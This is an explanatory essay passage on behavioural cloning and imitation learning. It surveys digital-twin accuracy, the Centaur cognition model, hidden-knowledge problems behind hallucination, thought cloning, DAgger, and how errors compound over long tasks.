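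A later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* compares simulations built from different kinds of record. Those built from interviews predicted participants' answers 83 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers when asked again. The figure was 82 per cent for surveys, 86 per cent for interviews and surveys together, and 74 per cent for demographic facts alone. The small gain from combining interviews and surveys suggests that more self-description of the same kind would add little.

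Researchers call a simulation of this sort a digital twin. The largest public collection, Twin-2K-500, draws on more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7 per cent for its twins, or about 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency. How impressive that is depends on how well a model would do without knowing anything about the person.

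Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and asked their twins the same questions. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to its human's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answers 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers than others also gave higher answers.

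| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra answers brought almost no gain in accuracy over demographic facts. They did make the twins better at distinguishing between people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues explain how accuracy and correlation can diverge. If two similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4, a model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while one given their full records might answer 3 and 5. The second model ranks them correctly, but both models are off by one point on average.

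The twins did not predict averages reliably either. Their mean answers differed from the human means by 0.35 standard deviations on average, so they were about as informative as a survey of ten people. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the humans'. The record moved the model's answers in roughly the right direction, but they stayed too close to the answers it would have given for anyone.

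The twins also tended to give correct answers to factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. They showed a strong, human-like preference for the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the famous experiment. A high score on a well-known experiment may therefore reflect published findings about people in general more than a particular person's record.

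These results came from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Jia, Sharma and colleagues found similar limits in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). They built simulations from panel members' answers before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers. Using these earlier answers improved the match to the overall distribution of responses, especially on stable attributes and values. Predictions for individuals remained limited, and the simulations failed to reproduce how different answers went together in the same people.

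*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict someone's personality questionnaire results from text they had written. Many achieved low average errors by guessing close to typical scores, which is accurate for people near the middle, but the low average hides failures on people with unusually high or low traits. GPT-4 showed the most convincing signs of predicting individuals, but only within limits. On current evidence, a short record combined with general knowledge of people captures group tendencies better than individual traits.

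### Centaur

The twins mostly relied on a general model that was given text about someone. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, which comes closer to behavioural cloning. The team wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices. They computed the log loss only on the participants' responses, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

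Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a probability of about 0.64 for Centaur and 0.56 for Llama. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments left out of its training, including one on logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately excluded.

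Centaur predicts individuals in a limited sense, because it uses a participant's earlier choices in the session to predict the next one. Binz and colleagues also found that, run by itself on one task, it reproduced the spread of learning strategies in the population, not just the average. But the training data contain little information about who the participants were, and the team lists age, personality and social background as information still to add. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for digital twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older Llama model or because the format of their questions was unfamiliar to it.

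Centaur's critics have concentrated on how it behaves when it isn't given human choices. Namazova and colleagues had it play the reversal task with its own choices fed back to it. It adapted only weakly when the odds changed, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama without the extra training adapted better, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The target behaviour in this test came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people.

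In another task, players decide whether to explore an uncertain option, and the two teams disagree about how closely Centaur matches people. Binz and colleagues found that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not change with the number of turns left in the way people's did. A clone can match people's totals without making its choices in the same order or for the same reasons.

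In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to always choose the option labelled J. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the psychologists' models did, and on two of the tasks it did so even when given only the sequence of past choices. Habits such as repeating or alternating are part of human behaviour, so a model can legitimately use them, but one that relies on them may go wrong when new instructions should change what people do. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so its predictions depended at least partly on the task.

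Other tests took Centaur further from its training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and found that language models, including Centaur, no longer consistently matched people's responses. Training on the choices in 160 experiments also did not give Centaur a human memory limit. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven.

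Centaur is still useful for tasks similar to those it was trained on. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to develop theories that also held for people. The task resembled one in the training data, and each choice was independent of the last, so the model could not drift away from human behaviour over a long sequence.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the cognition behind it. The objection matters for psychology, but an engineer who wants a working copy doesn't need an explanation if the copy behaves correctly in new situations.

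### Adding recordings of the brain

Another way to reduce underdetermination is to record more than behaviour. *WBE and DRL*, a 2018 proposal by the writer Gwern, suggests using brain recordings and eye movements as additional training signals. It describes this as a middle way between training a network from scratch and whole brain emulation, which would scan one brain in detail and simulate it. In one version, researchers would record many people's brains while showing them the same images. They would train a network to match one person's activity, adjust the network's starting point so that it could learn such matches more easily, and repeat this with other people. The aim was to find what brains have in common, so success would be a step towards general intelligence rather than towards a copy of any one person.

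At the fork, a driver's steering shows only that they went left. Eye tracking might show that they first looked at a sign for the station, and a brain recording that they had begun preparing to turn right. Two policies that agree on every recorded turn could differ in what they look at or prepare to do, so the extra signals might rule one of them out. Eye tracking would also help the learner find the small part of the visual input that mattered.

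Jiang lists other things detailed recordings could reveal, including error signals, shifts of attention and unreported emotions. But a word can be active in the brain's language system while the person is still choosing among several. An imitator trained to output everything it could decode would say things the person had decided not to say. The recorded actions are still needed to show what the person chose.

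The practical difficulty is that the recordings are coarse. EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp, and fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, both blur together the activity of very many nerve cells. One commenter on the proposal argued that models trained on such signals would miss the important logic of how the brain works. Gwern replied that the field had received far less effort than ordinary machine learning, and that it was surprising the prototypes worked at all.

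Some attempts to use brain recordings had not worked. Gwern later drew attention to a 2018 analysis by Li and colleagues of an experiment in which researchers claimed to identify, from EEG, what kind of picture a person was viewing. The researchers had shown all the pictures of each kind together. Because brain signals drift over time, a program could infer the kind of picture from when the recording was made. When Li and colleagues mixed the pictures up, the method failed. An image classifier built with random codes also did at least as well as one built with the EEG data.

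By 2019 Gwern's list of related work included a collection of eye movements from people playing Atari games and an attempt to train the language model BERT on brain recordings. Binz and colleagues later found that training a network on people's choices, with no brain data, made its internal activity somewhat better at predicting the brain's. Centaur's internal activity predicted fMRI recordings from 94 people making choices better than Llama's did throughout the network. With recordings of people reading sentences, the advantage was very small and reached statistical significance only when the team pooled the network's layers.

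## Knowledge that the recording does not show

Even a complete recording of what a person said and did would leave out some of what they knew. Suppose a driver turns right only when a passenger asks for the station, which happens on a fifth of trips. An imitator trained on recordings without sound would turn right on a random fifth of its trips, whether or not a passenger had asked for the station. If every right turn in the recordings led to a stop at the station, the imitator would probably stop there too, even with a passenger who wanted to go somewhere else.

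### A prize and a frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through a very small version of this problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and the demonstrator opens that box. The record shows which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not the tip.

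The demonstrator opens each box half the time, so the imitator learns to open either with probability 1/2. In the record, the opened box always contained the prize, so the imitator also learns to predict a prize with certainty once a box is open. Both predictions are correct for the demonstrator, whose choice shows where the prize is. But when the imitator picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the imitator treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is, although the two are unconnected.

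Their remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, which box has the prize), a the action and o what the imitator then observes. The two ways of updating beliefs about θ are:

Own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

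Own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an informed demonstrator would have chosen that action. The imitator can still learn from what it finds in the box.

If that term is left in, it can outweigh direct evidence of failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The demonstrator knew which machine was best and played it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. If the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, the probability rises to 33 per cent, and after a second losing play it reaches 50 per cent. In one simulated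 run, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled mainly on machine 2. In all three runs that used interventions, the imitator was playing mostly machine 1 by the end.

To train an imitator to behave in the second way, Ortega and colleagues let it choose an action and then ask the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, what they would have done at that point. This resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger becomes less necessary as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator, whereas the self-delusion remains however flexible the model is and however much data it has.

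A fixed recording cannot supply these answers. Suppose a recording shows the demonstrator opening box 1 and finding the prize. If the learner opens box 2, the recording cannot show what happens next. Another recording that begins with box 2 does not help, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires some assumptions about what the hidden facts might be. The limit on the ideal learner's total error does not prevent this problem, because it applies to predictions about the demonstrator, which were already correct.

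How much this matters depends on how soon the imitator's observations reveal the hidden fact. If the boxes were glass, there would be no problem, because the imitator could see inside. In conversation, a user may state plainly what they want, or may leave a model to rely on its own earlier guesses. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked. A model trained on text by people who knew the menu treats its own earlier sentence about cheeseburgers as evidence that cheeseburgers are available.

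### Guesses in the form of statements

Hidden knowledge also affects how often an imitator asks for information. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) argues that an imitator asks as often as its demonstrator did, even if it knows much less. Imagine a doctor who has known her patients for years and chooses between penicillin and an alternative without asking about allergies. If h stands for what she knows about the patient and x for the prescription, the imitator learns:

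P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h)

An imitator that draws a prescription from this distribution is in effect guessing whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, then prescribing as if someone had checked. If one patient in ten is allergic, it gives the alternative to a random tenth of patients, so nine in ten of the allergic patients get penicillin. The imitator doesn't ask patients about allergies because the doctor it copies never asked.

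Gao considers this dangerous partly because nothing signals that information is missing. An imitator that knows more than the demonstrator has the opposite problem, and wastes effort asking questions whose answers it does not need. Imitation can also go wrong when the two have the same information but differ in skill. If using a calculator carries a small penalty, an imitator that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use the calculator too rarely, because it copies how often the demonstrator used it.

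Much of the text that language models learn from also doesn't show how the writer knew what they wrote. A person who writes down someone's date of birth has usually looked it up or been at the birth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

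The log loss explains why a base model tends to state a guess as fact. If the training text never gave someone's birthday, the model does best by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of 5.9 when a page states the true one. A model that kept 99 per cent of its probability for "I don't know" would lose 10.5 on the same page. Admitting ignorance lowers the loss only where writers admitted it, and people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. The model's probabilities are well calibrated, since each date is right about one time in 365. But when it generates a sentence, it gives a single date with no sign of doubt, as a writer who had checked would.

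In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors follow from fitting a finite body of text, even if the text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, a base model's rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing altogether. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Adding admissions of ignorance to the text would not remove most of the errors. The theorem concerns records of realistic size, since a perfect predictor trained on unlimited correct text would make no errors.

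### Training on correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning, the stage after text prediction, trains a language model to imitate answers that people or other models have written to sample questions. In a 2023 lecture reported by the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that this stage can teach a model to make things up. For example, the training set might pair a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model already has that fact, it learns to produce it when asked. The set might also pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the base model was never trained on that fact, fine-tuning teaches it to name a film without having the information to identify it.

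Yoav Goldberg (2023) describes two possible results of training a model on a human-written answer that relies on a fact the model lacks. The model might memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good. Or it might generalise, as its trainers hope, and learn to answer without the relevant knowledge. The people who write the answers cannot see which facts the model has, so they cannot tell where to add examples of answering "I don't know", and a model may learn from such examples to refuse whole subjects. Training a small model on ChatGPT's answers causes the same problem, because those answers can draw on facts the small model lacks. Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that a model has to learn from rewards when to admit uncertainty.

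Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a version of this claim on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model each factual question using ten prompts, took 17 answers to each prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

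The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, before the model had learned most of them. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole set, and its errors on other questions had grown in proportion to the unknown facts it had learned. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had answered reliably fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end. When the training set consisted of facts that the base model sometimes got right, accuracy on those questions fell from 98.4 to 97.5 per cent.

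That result fits Schulman's argument, but it could also arise because learning new facts damages old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reasoned that if fine-tuning teaches a general habit of ungrounded answering, any unknown facts should have the same effect. So they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by 39 percentage points. Random codes lowered it by at most 4 points, even with a million places. With 10,000 places, the damage rose steadily as the invented names became more similar to real cities in the network's internal representation.

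Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece shifts the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the network represents the two names similarly. They reduced the loss in their standard experiment from about 15 points to 2 by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities while it learned the new facts.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but only a partial test of Schulman's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model used to answer the question correctly. Their figures would not show whether a model had picked up the habit of inventing answers to questions it could never have answered. Other researchers have studied those questions directly. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that training examples beyond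 the base model's knowledge are crucial in shaping its errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that a fine-tuned model, when asked something it does not know, imitates the answers that came with unknown examples in training.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke each training answer into separate claims and, for each claim, asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five questions twice each. A claim counted as known if the model recalled it on at least two of the questions and contradicted it on no more than two. They then built three training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and the same 302 refusals, and varied only which claims the answers kept. Finally, they asked each trained model for short biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against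 Wikipedia.

| Share of factual claims in training that the base model knew | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Supported claims as a share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet only the first model refused often. This is probably because its training set consistently paired subjects the base model knew with answers and subjects it did not know with refusals, while the other two sets mixed them. The result supports Schulman, but it comes from one small model, and the answers in the first set contained more claims on average. The first model's caution also led it to omit many true statements, and nearly half of the claims it did make lacked support.

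The remedy also changes what the model imitates. Becker and colleagues removed claims outside the model's knowledge by rewriting the human answers to fit that particular model. It therefore copies what a knowledgeable person might write if they had only the model's knowledge, rather than what that person would write.

### Tacit knowledge

Some knowledge is never written down because the people who have it cannot put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and how sharply depends on the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

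Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle to learning from text, but much less of one to cloning actions. No written account of how to balance a bicycle is detailed enough to teach it, whereas a sensor on the handlebars would record every correction the rider makes. Michie and Sammut took up behavioural cloning for this reason. The recording also needs to include the information the rider responds to, such as the sense of balance, which a helmet camera would capture only indirectly.

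Recordings also omit much deliberate thought. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then moves a knight could describe many of the lines she considered, but the record contains only the move. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a finished essay leaves out its drafts. A model trained on finished proofs therefore gets very few examples of a mathematician noticing that an approach has failed and going back, which people need to do repeatedly when they face an unfamiliar problem.

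### Training on recorded reasoning

An obvious response is to record the thinking as well. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent to produce a sentence of thought at each step and then an action based on it. The training loss at each step has two parts:

−α log π(thought | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log π(action | mission, observations, thought)

The first part penalises the agent for failing to predict the demonstrator's thought, and α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, is the weight on that penalty. The second part is ordinary behavioural cloning with the thought as an extra input.

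Hu and Clune tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms in which an agent has to carry out written instructions such as putting one object next to another. The agent sees only the seven by seven squares in front of it, and not through walls or closed doors, so it has to explore. The thoughts in the experiment came from a program that solves the mazes by fixed rules, not from people, despite the paper's subtitle, *Learning to Think while Acting by Imitating Human Thinking*. They translated the program's internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore", and collected a million demonstrations, with some random thoughts and actions mixed in as noise.

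The agent trained on thoughts learned much faster than an ordinary clone and solved more of the unseen mazes at the end of training. It received extra information in training but none during the test. In one maze, a purple ball blocked its way to a purple box, so it made a new plan to move the ball. It then put the ball down elsewhere and returned to its original goal.

Hu and Clune hoped to extend the method to online videos of people talking while they play games or carry out tasks. The program's sentences described the states that produced its actions, but people talking over a video leave out a great deal, explain things afterwards and make unrelated remarks, such as asking viewers to subscribe.

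Most text comes with no commentary, so later projects have tried to reconstruct it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats human writing as a compressed record of the thinking behind it. It trains a model to infer the missing thoughts as text, then to learn from both the original and the reconstruction. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) had language models write out the background knowledge, decisions and checks that might lie behind expert documents, then trained Google's Gemma 2 9B further on the result. Thoughts reconstructed from legal texts raised the model's score on science and mathematics questions by 4.3 points, which suggests it learned something more general than law. But nobody checked the reconstructions against what the lawyers had been thinking, and some of the gain may have come from the abilities of the models that wrote the reconstructions. Many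 current models instead acquire much of their written reasoning through training by reward.

### Whether predicting actions recovers the thinking

Arguably, cloning does not need recorded thoughts, because a model must reconstruct what caused people's actions to predict them well enough. For example, a record might contain sums of two five-digit numbers and their answers, without any working. There are about 8 billion such sums. A model trained on only a few thousand that reliably predicts the answers to new ones must have found some way to add. The person who made the record carried digits in their head, and the model has to do something equivalent, although nobody recorded that step.

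This argument applies to hidden reasoning but not to hidden facts. The two numbers in a sum determine the answer, so a good enough model can bring its loss close to zero. In the game with the boxes, nothing recorded before the demonstrator chooses determines where the prize is, so no model can get its average loss on that choice below 0.69, however well it reconstructs the demonstrator's reasoning. Most human behaviour depends on both hidden reasoning and hidden facts. For example, a model could in principle work out the doctor's medical reasoning from her other cases, but not the patient's history, which also affects what she prescribes.

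Training may not recover a person's reasoning even when it could be inferred from the recording. The model may instead learn a shortcut that gives the same answers on the recorded data but different answers elsewhere, as Centaur may have done in the reversal task. A network may also lack the steps of computation that the person used to reach the answer, and predicting someone's conclusion can be harder than reaching it oneself.

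As a control, Hu and Clune trained a second agent with almost the same architecture, including the part that generates thoughts, but penalised it only for wrong actions. This agent could use that part for any internal calculation that helped, but it did substantially worse than the agent trained on the program's thoughts. A million demonstrations of the actions were therefore not enough for it to learn to plan equally well. A defender of the opposing case can reply that far more demonstrations might have been enough.

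Researchers could test this by training both agents on steadily larger records. If the agent trained on actions alone catches up, it has recovered what the thoughts supplied, or something equally useful. If it levels off at a lower success rate, it did not learn enough from the actions, at least with that kind of network. Researchers could also look for the program's current goal, such as finding a key, in the internal activity of the agent trained on actions alone. If they found the goal there and could change the agent's behaviour by altering it, that would be strong evidence that the agent had reconstructed it.

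Testing agents in mazes unlike those in training would help to expose shortcuts. Hu and Clune report that the advantage of training on thoughts grew as the test tasks became less like the training data. This would be expected if the agents trained on actions had relied partly on regularities of familiar mazes. Making the same comparison with data from human players would require recordings of them thinking aloud. The results would be harder to interpret, because people sometimes give reasons that had little to do with what they did, and training on those reasons could make a model worse at predicting their moves.

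## Errors and situations outside the recording

A system that imitates recorded behaviour can meet situations the recording doesn't cover, either through its own mistakes or because the world changes. A driving system might drift onto the verge, where the recorded driver never went, or reach a flooded road that was dry throughout the recording. Engineers can do a lot to address the system's mistakes, because the human driver could easily demonstrate how to get back onto the road, but they can't record every change in the world in advance.

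### How small errors compound

Suppose an imitator has to act for H steps, and in situations like the recorded ones it chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. If a mistake costs one step and does no further harm, the expected loss is εH. In the worst case, one mistake takes the imitator somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is never more than εt. Adding this up over all the steps gives:

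Expected loss = Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH²

The loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a task of H = 1,000 steps, the imitator loses about 368 steps on average if its first error is fatal, and about 1 if each error affects only a single step. For a task of 100 steps, it loses about 4.9 steps in the first case and 0.1 in the second. When errors are fatal, making the task ten times as long therefore increases the loss about 75 times. A test on held-out recordings would not reveal the difference between fatal and single-step errors, because in both cases the imitator chooses the right action 99.9 per cent of the time in the demonstrator's situations.

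Reversible errors can do nearly as much damage as irreversible ones. For example, a program might lay black and white tiles alternately by looking at the last tile it laid. After one slip, every later tile is the wrong colour until another slip corrects the pattern. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a formula that fits this case. With the same ε and H, the result is about 284 wrong tiles.

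### DAgger and recoverability

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The method works as follows:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains a policy on the record.
2. The policy performs the task, and the engineers store every situation it reaches.
3. The demonstrator says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. The learner adds these answers to the record and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.

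Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times, and the engineers keep whichever policy does best in validation. In early rounds the demonstrator can also take the controls some of the time, so that less effort is wasted on situations that only a poor policy would reach. Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game, with a person as demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program. It outperformed earlier methods in both games.

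How much DAgger helps depends on recoverability, which is how easily the demonstrator could correct a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, DAgger's loss is at most about uεH plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. If a driver can recover from any single mistake in three steps, then with ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000 the bound is about 3 steps plus the constant. But if the road runs along a cliff, a single mistake can end the journey, so u is close to H and the bound is again about εH². Knowing what the demonstrator would do after the car has gone over doesn't help. An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree might avoid going over.

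### When the loss grows only in proportion to length

Foster and colleagues showed that behavioural cloning often does better on long tasks than the εH² bound suggests. For many years, researchers had expected it to do badly on such tasks because of that bound, which assumes a fixed ε. But a recording of a longer task also contains more examples to learn from, and under some conditions ε falls as H grows.

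Their proof considers whole episodes, meaning complete runs of the task. Let p be the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator's actions at least once in an episode. It can lose at most H steps in such an episode, so its expected loss is at most pH. The imitator and the demonstrator go through exactly the same situations until the first departure, so p is the same whichever of them is acting, and recordings of the demonstrator provide the right evidence about it. Foster and colleagues prove that, with log loss, p falls roughly in proportion to log(M)/n, where n is the number of recorded episodes and M is the number of policies the learner can represent. This expression does not contain H, so the bound on the loss is proportional to H instead of H².

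In the earlier example, with ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, p was about 63 per cent. If more recordings brought p down to 1 per cent, the error rate per step would be about 0.00001, and the expected loss would be at most 10 steps even if every error were fatal. The two bounds are consistent because the older one limits the loss for a given error rate, while the newer one indicates how low that rate should become.

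The result assumes realisability, meaning that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. It also assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural networks do. If the learner had a separate rule for each step, the amount to learn would grow with H, the loss could again grow with H², and DAgger could still do better than cloning. Foster and colleagues prove that, with shared parameters, no method of questioning the demonstrator improves on cloning across all problems, although questioning can help a great deal with particular ones. For example, the demonstrator's first move may be very hard to predict, but a mistake there may be easy to correct on the next move. DAgger can learn the correction from a few episodes, while a clone has to learn the first move.

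The demonstrator must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same state. People are not, as the driver at the fork showed. Foster and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator's actions in the same state vary, the number of recordings needed can grow with H² even if the other conditions hold, and that questioning the demonstrator does not prevent this in general. If no single action can raise or lower the expected result by much, the number grows only in proportion to H.

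Experiments by Foster and colleagues fit the theory. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the task's length from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that length alone would not change the demonstrator's score. As the tasks got longer, the share of the reward that the clone lost hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes supplied more data. The demonstrators were neural networks that always took their preferred action, and each clone had the same architecture with fresh random weights. This guaranteed that the clone could in principle represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly (realisability), but there would be no such guarantee with a human demonstrator.

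Two other tasks gave less clear results. In a simple driving game, performance got slightly worse on longer courses. When the clone had to close a series of brackets in the correct order, its failures clearly increased with the length of the series. Foster and colleagues attribute both effects mainly to the more complicated policy that longer versions require. The demonstrator networks' weights also grew, which supports this explanation.

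### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

No model is likely to represent a person's policy exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case, where realisability does not hold, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They found that the gap between the policy that training selects and the best one the learner could have represented can grow with the length of the text.

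This can happen because log loss penalises rare, severe failures heavily. Suppose model A is perfect except on one text in a thousand, which is in a dialect it cannot represent and adds an extra loss of 5 per token. Model B handles the dialect but is bad at openings, which adds an extra loss of 3 per text. If texts are 100 tokens long, A's average extra loss is 0.5 per text, so training selects A. At 1,000 tokens, A's average rises to 5, so training selects B. Yet A would write flawlessly in 999 cases out of 1,000, while B would give the right opening only about 5 per cent of the probability it should have.

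Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which reflects how much two probability distributions over whole texts differ. In one of their examples, minimising log loss selects a model whose squared distance from the demonstrator is greater than the best available model's by a factor of the order of the text's length in tokens. For texts of 1,000 tokens, if the best model's squared distance were 0.0001, the selected model's could be of the order of 0.1. The drop in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be as large as the unsquared distance, so the possible drop would rise from 0.01 to around 0.3.

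Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that changing the loss cannot remove this dependence on length, as long as the new loss is still a sum of separate losses for each token. This barrier is less severe in practice than it sounds. The problem they construct to prove it uses a separate rule for each position in the text, which a real language model does not, and the best available policy differs from the demonstrator's by only 2⁻ᴴ for a text of H tokens. At 100 tokens, even 100 times that difference is negligible. They say finding a stronger example is an open problem.

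A method that scores whole sequences can in principle avoid the growth in error, so the recordings contain enough information. But that method takes too much computation for general use. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, even for a simple class of models.

### Errors in steering

An imitator can reproduce words and chess moves exactly because they are discrete, but it can only approximate continuous actions such as a steering angle or the force of a grip. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors of this kind can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a one-millimetre error that grows by 5 per cent at each step would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

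This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. Each has a demonstrator whose corrections steady that machine but would destabilise the other. Leaving the controls alone would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. However the learner imitates them, it will make at least one machine unstable. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

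The proof for stable systems covers imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of added randomness. It does not cover action chunking, a common technique in robotics in which the robot plans several movements at once and carries them out before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself. Between observations, the robot cannot make its errors worse by reacting to them.

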